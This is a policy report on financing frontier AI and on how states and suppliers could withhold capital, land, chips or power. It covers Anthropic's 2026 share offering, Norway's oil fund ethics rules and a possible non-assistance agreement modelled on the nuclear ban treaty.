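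Companies that mainly develop AI rely more on selling shares. Anthropic's public offering in November raised about $81 billion, the most in history, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). The banks that ran the sale then bought extra shares, which took the total to $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of this, and existing shareholders who sold some of their shares received the rest (Anthropic, 2026).

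| Source of money | Example from 2026 | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | About $500 billion of spending planned by Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, partly from borrowing | Nobody outside the company |
| Bonds | More than $300 billion from the largest cloud companies | Bond buyers worldwide |
| Private rounds | $30 billion for Anthropic in February and $65 billion in May | Asset managers, venture capital firms, state funds |
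| Public shares | $93.5 billion in Anthropic's offering | Anyone who can buy shares in New York |
| Suppliers | $26 billion for Anthropic from seven chip and cloud companies | The suppliers |

Suppliers have a special reason to invest, because much of their money comes back to them as sales. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to lend it money for the rent, and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Google and AMD, another chip designer, had already promised $12.5 billion of the suppliers' $26 billion, so only about half was new money.

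### What state funds own

Singapore has one of the largest known state investments in Anthropic. Its fund GIC helped lead the May funding round, and Temasek, another Singaporean state investor, and Abu Dhabi's MGX also took part, according to GIC (2026). EconoTimes' *GIC Plans to Stay Invested in Anthropic After Nasdaq IPO* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that GIC put more than $4.5 billion into three rounds and that its stake was worth about $15 billion at the November offer price. That stake is about 1% of the company at the $1.5 trillion valuation given in The Irish Times' *Anthropic raises $81bn in record IPO* (2026).

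MGX has also invested in OpenAI and in Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. The Qatar Investment Authority joined Anthropic's September 2025 funding round. Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, announced in February 2026 that it had invested $3 billion in xAI. Gulf governments often offer data center sites along with such investments, so a company refused investment could lose access to those sites too.

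Norway's fund does not normally invest in private companies, so it took no part in these rounds. But it owns shares in thousands of listed companies, including Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia, and so finances frontier AI projects indirectly.

### Removing the state funds from one round

The May round, Series H, is the latest in which Anthropic named state funds among its investors. It raised $65 billion, including $15 billion that investors had promised earlier. The funds' individual contributions are not public. If GIC spent its whole $4.5 billion in May and MGX and Temasek each matched it, which is a deliberately high guess, the three funds supplied $13.5 billion, or 27% of the $50 billion of new money.

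If all three had refused, the other new investors would have had to put in 37% more. Google was an obvious replacement because in April it had promised Anthropic up to $30 billion more if the company met certain milestones (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic could also have attracted buyers by accepting a valuation below the round's $900 billion, which excluded the new money, and selling more of the company for the same $65 billion.

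| Price cut | Value before the new money | Share of Anthropic sold |
|---|---|---|
| None | $900 billion | 6.7% |
| 10% | $810 billion | 7.4% |
| 20% | $720 billion | 8.3% |
| 50% | $450 billion | 12.6% |

If the valuation had been 20% lower, the existing owners would have given up about 1.5 percentage points more of the company. They could have accepted that, since Anthropic's valuation had risen from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May. Anthropic would still have received $65 billion and bought the same chips.

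The November offering suggests Anthropic would not have needed much of a discount. Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) describes strong demand on the first morning. At that day's closing price, the shares Anthropic sold were worth about $15.6 billion more than it had charged for them, which is more than the high guess for all three state funds. Anthropic might not have been able to sell every share at that price, and the stock fell below the offer price within a week. But by 4 December it was about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026).

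GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, would have missed over $10 billion in gains by refusing to invest in Anthropic, since its investment has more than tripled in value. Its refusal would have delayed Anthropic little, if at all. Selling its shares now would not cost Anthropic any cash.

### When money is hard to replace

Anthropic depends on outside money much more than Google does. According to Seglsten (2026), *Anthropic går på børs i USA* ("Anthropic goes public in the US"), its listing documents show very fast growth but a sharply rising loss. The company has promised to pay about $70.7 billion, nearly all for computing, in the twelve months from the end of September, and roughly $900 billion over a much longer period. If investors had refused to buy its shares, it would have had to borrow heavily or cancel some of those contracts.

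That danger is smaller now. Zinner estimates that Anthropic will keep about $117 billion from the November sales after fees, enough to cover about 20 months of commitments at the current rate. A state fund that refused to invest in December 2026 would therefore have much less effect than one that refused a year earlier. Google can cover most of its AI spending from advertising and cloud sales, so even a boycott by every state fund would at most make it borrow more or buy back fewer shares.

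In a credit squeeze, lenders and investors pull back at the same time, so a company turned down by one may not find another at a reasonable price. Suppliers would probably pull back too, because a fall in AI spending would reduce their own sales. State funds can invest when others can't, since they have no depositors who can withdraw their money. In November 2007, after losses on American mortgages weakened Citigroup, it sold the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority $7.5 billion of securities paying 11% a year.

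Citigroup accepted those terms because it needed capital quickly and had few alternatives. An AI company in the same position might agree to outside safety testing or a slower training schedule, as well as a high return for the investor. A government that wants leverage over such a company would therefore do better to keep money ready for a time when capital is scarce than to boycott a popular share sale. But it would have to be willing to invest if the company agreed, so this strategy does not suit a state that objects to frontier AI altogether. The government's own budget might also be tight when capital is scarce.

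### Norway suspends its exclusion rules

Norway had the best-known system for refusing to invest on ethical grounds, but suspended it when exclusions might have extended to the largest technology companies. Norges Bank, the central bank, manages Norway's wealth fund and decided which companies to exclude with advice from an ethics council. In August 2025 it excluded Caterpillar over Israel's use of the company's bulldozers. The US State Department said it was "very troubled" by the sale, according to Reuters' *Norway pauses wealth fund’s ethical divestments*.

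Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025) reports that Finance Minister Jens Stoltenberg feared the sale of Caterpillar shares would become a "template". The reasoning that made Caterpillar responsible for Israel's use of its bulldozers could also apply to companies that supplied Israel with cloud computing. The council planned to look next at Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. Francesca Albanese, a UN special rapporteur, had written that the three gave almost the whole Israeli government access to their cloud and AI technology.

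On 4 November 2025 the government proposed suspending the rules, and parliament approved this the same day by 85 votes to 17, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025). The governing Labour Party needed conservative votes because its usual allies on the left opposed the change. In The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules* (2025), Stoltenberg justifies the suspension by saying the existing rules might have led an independent body to withdraw from some of the world's largest companies, which would undermine the fund's purpose as a broad global investor.

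About 70% of the $2.1 trillion fund was in shares, and the seven biggest American technology companies made up more than 15% of those holdings, or at least $220 billion. The $230 billion in Bloomberg's headline therefore seems to cover all seven companies, although Stoltenberg named only three as facing an examination. The amount at immediate risk was smaller, and the council had not yet recommended selling any of it.

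The dispute was about Israel's use of cloud services and AI, not the risks of developing more capable models. But it shows how a government might react if its fund considered divesting from frontier AI companies for any reason, since most of the same companies would be involved.

Under the temporary rules, the council can still look for companies that violate the guidelines, but it can only report them to Norges Bank. The bank may question a company, vote against its board and possibly sell shares under its ordinary investment mandate, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025), but it may not exclude a company on ethical grounds.

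### What the review proposed

The committee that proposed letting the fund buy shares in allied nuclear weapon makers also proposed changes that would protect technology companies. Norges Bank would normally try to influence a company first and exclude it only if that failed, according to *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), published by NHH, the business school where one committee member teaches. The council would keep assessing companies but no longer recommend what to do about them.

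Before excluding a company, the bank would also have to consider whether the fund could remain broad and diversified without it. *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?* ("Are we rewarding the bully in the White House?") (Schjerva, 2026) calls this rule "too big to exclude" and points out that the committee set no size threshold for it. The bank would have to weigh possible retaliation by the company's home country as well, so an American company would be less likely to be excluded than an equally harmful one from a small country.

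Under another proposal, a company that sells a generic product would normally not be excluded if a customer uses it for serious abuses. Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft rents out computing power to a very wide range of customers. If this proposal were adopted, a future government that wanted the fund to stop financing frontier AI projects would have trouble excluding either company for what its customers train.

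The fund would still publish its exclusions and the reasons for them. However, *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?* ("More business, less ethics?") (Tollersrud, 2026) reports that the council's advice to the bank would no longer be public. Norwegians might therefore not learn when the bank kept a company in the fund despite the council's concerns.

None of this is law yet. The temporary rules apply until a new framework replaces them, which Norway's trade union confederation, LO (2026), expects to happen in 2027.

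### What exclusion costs a fund that tracks the market

Norway's fund mostly follows an index, so it owns a small part of nearly every large listed company. The Norwegian government attributes about 97% of the fund's value to money paid in and the return on that index. Excluding a few weapon makers hardly changes the fund's return, but excluding companies that make up 15% of its shares could change it a lot.

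If the excluded companies earned ten percentage points more than the rest of the market in a year, the fund's return on shares would be 1.5 points lower. On about $1.5 trillion of shares, that is around $22 billion, or roughly a third of what the government normally aims to spend from the fund each year (3% of its value). If the excluded companies did ten points worse, the fund would gain the same amount. Excluding them is therefore a large bet against them, not a certain loss. But a finance minister whose fund pays for about a quarter of the national budget has good reason to avoid such a bet.

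Recent returns made refusing to invest look even less attractive. The fund's shares returned more than 70% in three years, with technology companies contributing heavily, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Geopolitisk risiko og konsentrasjonsrisiko i aksjeindeksen for Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2026) ("Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the fund's equity index"). The bank warned that Norway cannot expect such returns to continue.

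Retaliation could cost the fund more. Devdiscourse's *Norway's wealth fund grapples with conflicting ethics expectations at home and abroad* reports that over half the fund is invested in the United States. The bank's letter cites an expert council's warning that foreign governments could tax the fund more heavily, restrict it or, in the extreme case, confiscate its assets. Confiscation by an ally seems very unlikely, but if relations worsened, the fund could not quickly move half its money out of the United States.

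Norway would have run these risks for little effect on the companies. Its fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, and by the formula applied earlier to nuclear weapon makers, selling its Microsoft shares would barely raise the company's cost of capital. Exclusion would still have carried a stigma, since other investors have copied the Norwegian model. Arild Hermstad, who leads the Greens, objected that under the new approach, "if you are a big enough company, you can do whatever you want". His criticism of the rule is fair, although selling would not have stopped the companies either.

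### Voting instead of selling

An investor that sells its shares also gives up its votes, and the buyer may care less about the company's conduct. Berk and van Binsbergen, whose model gave the small effects on the cost of capital, conclude that investors who want to change companies should hold shares and use their rights as owners. Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales reach a similar conclusion in *Exit versus Voice* (2022). In their model, shareholders can vote to stop a company from doing harm if most of them care about it even slightly, whereas shares sold in protest go to investors who care only about profit.

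A small shareholder can sometimes win a vote. In 2021 the investment firm Engine No. 1 owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil and got three of its candidates onto the board because much larger shareholders voted for them. Norway's fund has also used its votes on AI. In 2024 it supported a proposal that Apple report on its use of AI. The proposal lost but won more than a third of the votes. In December 2025, a month after the suspension, the fund backed a proposal that Microsoft report on the risks of working in countries with serious human rights problems. Shareholders rejected it.

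An index fund gives up little by voting, since it keeps the shares and their returns. But those proposals were only requests for reports. To support a proposal to stop training more capable models, shareholders would have to vote against the growth that many of them bought the shares for, and American boards can usually ignore such proposals even when they pass.

At several AI companies, outside shareholders can't win a shareholder vote. The founders of Alphabet and Meta hold shares with extra votes, which give them a majority of the votes. Anthropic's seven founders jointly control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which elects three of its seven directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, but their shares carry no vote on general matters. GIC could therefore do more by setting conditions before it invests than by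 voting afterwards.

Votes matter more at Microsoft and Nvidia, where no founder holds a majority of them. Even there, a board has more reason to listen to a shareholder that might sell and publicly explain why. The Norwegian committee would keep exclusion as a last resort, but its rule on keeping the fund broadly invested would make the threat least believable against the largest companies.

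## Drafting an agreement not to assist frontier AI projects

A fund or host country that refuses a large AI company on its own mostly loses money, because another investor or country usually takes its place. Suppliers could have more effect if they agreed to refuse together, as the parties to the TPNW do. No such agreement exists for AI. The fullest draft that suppliers could borrow from is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China, rather than suppliers, would lead the proposed agreement, but it contains a duty not to assist and covers most of the choices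 a drafter would face.

### What people already agree to oppose

The TPNW's negotiators never had to argue about whether nuclear weapons were the thing to ban, but people who worry about advanced AI agree much less about what should stop. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the ban should last until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it. More than 71,000 people have signed the statement.

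The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" came from inside the industry and was more modest. Its signatories, who included senior executives, wanted tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). According to the text quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic had gone further in June by calling for a coordinated agreement to pause or slow frontier development temporarily (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control*).

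World leaders at the UN called for pacing and coordination in September. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but wrote that the situation required practical solutions.

Many signatories of the July letter might support suppliers that demanded inspections and a working off switch, but signing it did not mean agreeing that training the next model is wrong. A total ban on supply would appeal mainly to those who signed the 2025 statement. Neither text includes a call for suppliers to withhold anything.

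### Naming the forbidden activity

A training run is harder for an inspector to recognise than a warhead because it uses the same chips and electricity as a chatbot or a weather model. A drafter therefore has to define it by its size, result or aim.

| Definition | Example | What a supplier can know beforehand | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | The number of chips and how long they will run | Better training methods, or splitting up the run |
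| Capability | Training a model that can do AI research by itself | Little until the model exists | Weak tests, or hiding the results |
| Purpose | Any project meant to build superintelligence | What the company says about its plans | Describing the project differently |

MIRI's draft sets its limits by training compute. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations (single calculations on numbers) and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The upper limit is slightly below what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model in 2024, so the draft would forbid today's frontier training. Existing laws impose milder duties at higher thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier models applies above 10²⁶.

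A developer could get around a compute limit by training more efficiently. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. At that rate, a limit of 10²⁴ would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10²² after four years to block equally capable models. MIRI therefore also wants to ban research into better training methods, which is a far larger demand than anything in the TPNW.

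Developers could also split a training run across many small groups of chips. MIRI's draft leaves groups of up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips unmonitored, because they would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A hundred such groups working together could do it in about a week, if splitting the run didn't slow it down. To prevent this, the draft counts chips as one cluster if they are networked to work together, and restricts research into training across many sites. It also sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for further training of existing models, so that a company can't simply keep improving an old one.

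Capability is closer than compute to what people fear. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified level of capability are developed. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capability, but they chose compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. This is a serious problem for suppliers, because a chipmaker can't knowingly assist the creation of a dangerous model if even the developer doesn't know the model will be dangerous. Capability works better as a later trigger, under which members stop supplying a developer once tests show one of its models has passed an agreed level.

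A definition based on purpose is the easiest to evade. Several leading companies openly say that they want to build superintelligence, but they could stop saying so the day an agreement took effect. Today's leading companies also develop their most capable models and their commercial products together, which makes a superintelligence project harder to tell apart from civilian AI than some supporters of a ban expect. A secret military programme may be easier to distinguish. MIRI's draft avoids the need to prove intent by presuming that any unauthorised development above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence.

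A supplier agreement would probably work best if it combined a compute limit with this presumption and exceptions for narrow uses, such as the medical and self-driving systems that MIRI's draft would let its technical body exempt. The limit will need to change, but suppliers sign contracts years ahead. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change the limits immediately for thirty days. Inspectors could adapt to such a change more easily than a chip factory that has already committed its capacity to orders.

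### Who would be assisting

Norwegian People's Aid, in its test for nuclear weapons, counts conduct as assistance if it is causally linked to a forbidden act, contributes significantly to that act, and is done knowingly, and if the act is under way or close in time. In an agreement on frontier AI, the forbidden act might be a training run above an agreed size.

A foundry's AI chips contribute significantly to a training run, and the developer installs them within months. How much the foundry knows about their use depends on the customer. If it makes processors that Google designed for its own data centers, it can hardly claim ignorance. Nvidia's chips go to thousands of buyers, many of whom will never train a large model, so the foundry knows that some chips will end up in forbidden runs, but not which ones. Much like an exporter of parts that fit both nuclear and conventional missiles, it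 would have to make Nvidia disclose the final users. A drafter should treat a foundry that doesn't ask as if it knew.

A utility that powers a site used only to serve users is not directly assisting a forbidden run, because answering users' questions is not training. The site earns money for the next run and may free chips elsewhere for training, but selling reactor fuel to a nuclear-armed state has similar effects, and the usual reading of the TPNW allows such sales.

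This answer was easier to defend in 2025, when Scher and colleagues wrote that merely running existing models didn't obviously advance superintelligence much. A year later, the employees' letter was about the pace of automated AI development, in which running models do the research. A utility that knew a developer was running its own research agents at the site would be much closer to assisting. The utility can't learn this from the electricity meter, so the agreement would have to require the operator to declare it.

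The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor says that no fixed percentage makes a shareholding significant in every country, and that significance depends on who else owns the company and how much influence the shareholder has. By that standard, a fund's 3% stake in Anthropic would not be significant, because the founders control most of the general shareholder vote.

An AI agreement should forbid funds from giving a company new money above a certain sum, and leave the purchase of existing shares to each fund's own policy. The limit should be based on money rather than influence because the company needs money to buy chips, and it receives none when a fund buys existing shares from another investor. A fund that had bought 3% of Anthropic directly from the company in May 2026, at the valuation of $965 billion, would have given it about $29 billion, or nearly half of that funding round.

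A state that leases land for a training campus is the clearest case of assistance. The state knows the purpose from the planning application, the campus is essential to the training run, and the run will start soon after the campus opens. The state cannot defend the lease by arguing that land was available elsewhere.

A lease for an ordinary data center is harder, because the tenant can change after the government has signed, as happened at Narvik. The state would then be responsible if it learned of the new use and did nothing. It could protect itself with a clause in the lease that bans the runs the agreement forbids and ends the lease if one takes place.

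### A flat ban or supply on conditions

A flat ban is easier to check, since a customs officer only has to stop the shipment, and it makes the refusal more credible. Conditional supply keeps some leverage, because the project still needs the supplier, and it lets the host see part of what the project is doing. A host might demand regular inspections, outside testing of new models, and a right to shut the site down.

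Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that frontier AI development and deployment can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. How much a host could verify and audit depends on the access it gets. The table uses methods listed in MIRI's draft.

| Method | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring power, heat and network traffic | Whether the site is busy, with some clues about the kind of work | What is being trained, and for whom |
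| Cameras and resident inspectors | Whether anyone adds, removes or rewires chips | What the software does |
| Declared work, with samples run again | Whether the operator described that work honestly | Undeclared work, unless all chip time is accounted for |
| Controls built into the chips | Use in detail, with the option of switching chips off remotely | Tampering by a skilled state, for now |

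Occasional inspections wouldn't be enough at a large site. On MIRI's assumptions about chip speed, Colossus 2 in Tennessee could perform 10²⁴ operations in about eleven minutes if all its chips worked on one run. With 1% of the chips, it would take only about 19 hours. An inspector who came once a week could miss several forbidden runs, so either monitoring has to be continuous or the limit has to be much higher.

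A host can make monitoring easier by restricting the equipment. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than serving users did, so a host that wanted only a serving site could insist on slow connections. Developers will look for training methods that tolerate these, which is one reason MIRI wants to restrict research on such methods. Secure controls inside the chips would be more reliable. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that these controls would take two to five years to develop, and a year after that estimate they knew of no significant progress. Their draft requires operators to switch off chips whose activity nobody can verify.

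A host can require independent testing before a company runs a model there, but if the model was trained in another country, a bad result only keeps it off the host's chips. Similarly, if the host shuts off the power, the company still has any copy of the model it kept elsewhere. The right to shut down therefore works mainly against training that is still in progress. The host should write that right into the permit, or the company will claim compensation when the host uses it.

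An agreement could combine the two approaches, as MIRI's draft does. Members could refuse all supply for training runs above a high limit, supply smaller runs under inspection, and leave ordinary computing unrestricted. Small hosts would need a shared inspectorate, since few have staff who could read a developer's training code.

### The duty not to assist in existing drafts

Proposals for AI treaties have borrowed from arms control for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on training above a compute limit. It took some of its principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention, both of which forbid some kinds of assistance.

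Article VIII of MIRI's draft agreement expressly forbids parties to "assist, encourage, or share prohibited research", and lists funding, hosting, teaching, publishing and providing chips among the ways of doing so. The list is meant for projects divided among several countries. If a company in one country hired an engineer in another to operate chips in a third, each state would be responsible for stopping its own part. In a later essay on countries outside the agreement, MIRI explains that the duty would still apply to people and firms when they go abroad, so a researcher who moved to a non-member country to continue banned work would risk arrest.

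The duty not to assist covers only prohibited *research*, which leaves a gap for suppliers. Other articles of the draft bar parties from permitting large training runs on their own territory and set a presumption against selling chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. A pension fund that financed a large run based on known methods in a non-member state might break none of these rules. A supplier agreement should therefore forbid assistance with the run itself.

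In another respect, the draft would restrict suppliers far more than a ban on assistance would. It restricts the design of more efficient AI chips and any advance in making them, so TSMC or ASML could break the rules by improving a product it had not sold to anyone. Scher and colleagues think that a duty not to "assist, encourage, or induce" is too weak for superintelligence, because one success anywhere would endanger everyone. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeats that premise. A government that finds the premise convincing has good reason to want the stronger draft, but a government that is less sure could still agree not to assist frontier AI projects.

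Amadori, Alfour, Behrens and Miotti's 2025 plan is designed for middle powers, countries that can't build the leading models but supply or buy a lot of what the industry depends on. Members would impose comprehensive export controls on AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. They would agree in advance on red lines for AI research and on a penalty for crossing each one, from tighter export controls to complete economic isolation. The aim is to push the United States and China into a verification system like MIRI's without needing either to start it. The suppliers this report considers could therefore use the plan's duty to withhold, though its import restrictions and economic isolation go well beyond withholding.

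Most 2026 proposals are less detailed about suppliers. The AI Futures Project's August proposals concern domestic American regulation, although the group has also published an international plan. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues for a worldwide ban on the grounds that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

### When the duty should begin

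The first state to refuse to assist frontier AI projects loses business to other suppliers. A treaty can prevent this by letting states sign early but requiring them to refuse only once enough states have joined. In the treaty Amadori and colleagues propose, this requirement would begin once members have at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. They consider this enough to pressure a superpower, but reachable without one as a member. Until then, members can show that they are willing to refuse without losing business or provoking anyone.

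This threshold is flawed because it measures size rather than control over supply. India, Indonesia, Brazil, Mexico, Britain, France, Italy, Spain, Canada and Australia together have roughly 22% of world output and 29% of world population. They would meet both tests without the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, so American projects could keep buying almost everything they need to make chips.

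It would be better to set a separate trigger for each input. The duty to withhold lithography machines could begin once the Netherlands has joined. Germany should probably join too, because it could otherwise come under pressure to withhold mirrors and lasers from ASML. The duty to refuse land might wait until members host a large share of the data centers outside the United States and China. The duty to withhold investment would begin last, if at all, because there are so many other investors.

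If an agreement names the states that must ratify it, any one of them can block it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can't enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and several still haven't. The TPNW needed ratification by any 50 states, and took less than four years to enter into force. As a compromise, a drafter could require ratification by states that together account for a set share of the world's supply of each input, so that no government could block the agreement by itself unless it was the only supplier.

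Taiwan would need special treatment, since most governments don't recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound and accept inspections, as it already does with the NPT.

A delayed start also gives companies time to stockpile chips, sign long leases and build more at home while states are still joining. Signatories should therefore promise that every contract made after they sign will let them stop supplying when the duty begins.

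The agreement also needs rules for withdrawal. MIRI's draft requires a year's notice, as the TPNW does, but the departing state must also surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. For Taiwan, that would mean giving up its most valuable factories. Few suppliers would sign an agreement with such a clause. They would more easily accept a long notice period during which the duty not to assist continues.

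### Sharing losses and answering retaliation

A country with no AI industry could join a supplier agreement for almost nothing, while Taiwan could lose sales worth about a tenth of its GDP. MIRI recommends technical help and cost-sharing for poorer members, but mainly to help with the cost of monitoring. The agreement would need a fund to compensate members for lost sales.

A large group could afford these sums. A fifth of world output is roughly $23 trillion a year. Replacing all of ASML's sales outside China would take about 0.1% of that, and replacing TSMC's sales to North America about 0.4%. These figures overstate the need, since a company that produces less also has lower costs. The fund could base payments on each company's profits in the years before the refusal, which would discourage companies from claiming to have refused orders that never existed.

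Members could also respond to tariffs together. Since 2023, an EU law has allowed the bloc to respond with trade measures when another country uses economic pressure against an EU country. Amadori and colleagues want all members to trigger penalties at once, partly so that the target can't single out one government for retaliation.

A reader of their plan objected online that the United States could still pressure or reward governments one at a time until one gave way. One of the people who wrote the plan agreed that the first version had not addressed this and suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. Penalties would help against a trade offer, but they would do little to keep Taiwan or South Korea in if the United States threatened to withdraw its protection, which no other member could replace. Those two governments are the least likely to join, so a drafter should plan for an agreement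 that works without them.

Washington could also retaliate by ordering American AI providers to cut off the companies, hospitals and government offices that increasingly depend on their services. Nolan reports that export controls led to the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for weeks in 2026. The plan for middle powers makes this problem worse, because members would themselves restrict imports of the same services.

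Members could reduce the harm by preparing early. Developers have released many capable models that anyone can download, and a member with its own chips can keep running its copies whatever the US government does. These models may be less capable than the best American ones, but they would keep most services working. The agreement could also oblige members to share spare computing capacity. MIRI wants members to have access to the coalition's computing clusters too, mainly as a reward for joining.

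### Would refusal make matters worse?

If a careful host refuses, the project may go to a careless one. Norway, for example, might have demanded inspections that the next country won't. MIRI replies that outsiders can't do much without chips, and that the chips they already have will wear out or become obsolete. This is convincing for MIRI's own proposal, whose coalition includes the United States, China and the main chip suppliers. A group of host countries without any control over chips couldn't make this argument, and Singapore's pause suggests that the data centers would move elsewhere. Such hosts would do better to agree on common conditions than to refuse.

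A refusal that stopped every American project would still leave Chinese ones running. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Suppliers that want to slow AI would therefore have to withhold supplies from both countries, and China already does without most of what they could withhold. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that unilateral and coercive export controls endanger the international regimes that restrict weapons technology. Suppliers could more easily defend a rule that applied to every buyer than one aimed at a single rival.

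Critics could also say that an agreement would bind only weaker states. In MIRI's draft, the United States and China would initially be the only members of the governing council, each with a veto, and amendments that both accepted would bind everyone else. Other states with "specific leverage over AI development" might join the council later. The Netherlands would be wise to demand a seat before giving up control over ASML's exports, because it would have less to bargain with afterwards.

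Like the TPNW, an agreement among suppliers alone would not bind the superpowers, but its members would have something to withhold. The agreement would not need the clauses permitting force that appear in both plans. MIRI's draft would allow members to attack a data center as a last resort, and Amadori and colleagues' plan would let them claim a right of self-defence in extreme cases. Few middle powers could use such a right against the United States or China, and many voters who would support refusing to sell chips would not support bombing a data center.

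Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, recommends that middle powers instead help the United States beat China and use its need for their help to obtain a share of the benefits. It expects American companies to build superintelligence first, making the United States economically dominant. It also argues that a country that refused to help would lose its influence over how the technology is used. Amadori and colleagues call this kind of alliance the "Vassal's Wager", because the weaker country has to hope that its protector will respect its sovereignty after winning.

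Both strategies depend on the same suppliers having something that the United States can't quickly replace. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can't match American or Chinese AI alone but can preserve some freedom of choice together, which would help them either bargain or refuse. A government that believes superintelligence would probably kill everyone gains nothing from a share of the benefits, so Forethought's advice is only for governments that think it can be built safely. Those governments would still have to collect their share early, because if the United States became as dominant as Forethought expects, it would no longer need Dutch machines or Korean memory, and nobody could make it keep a promise to share.
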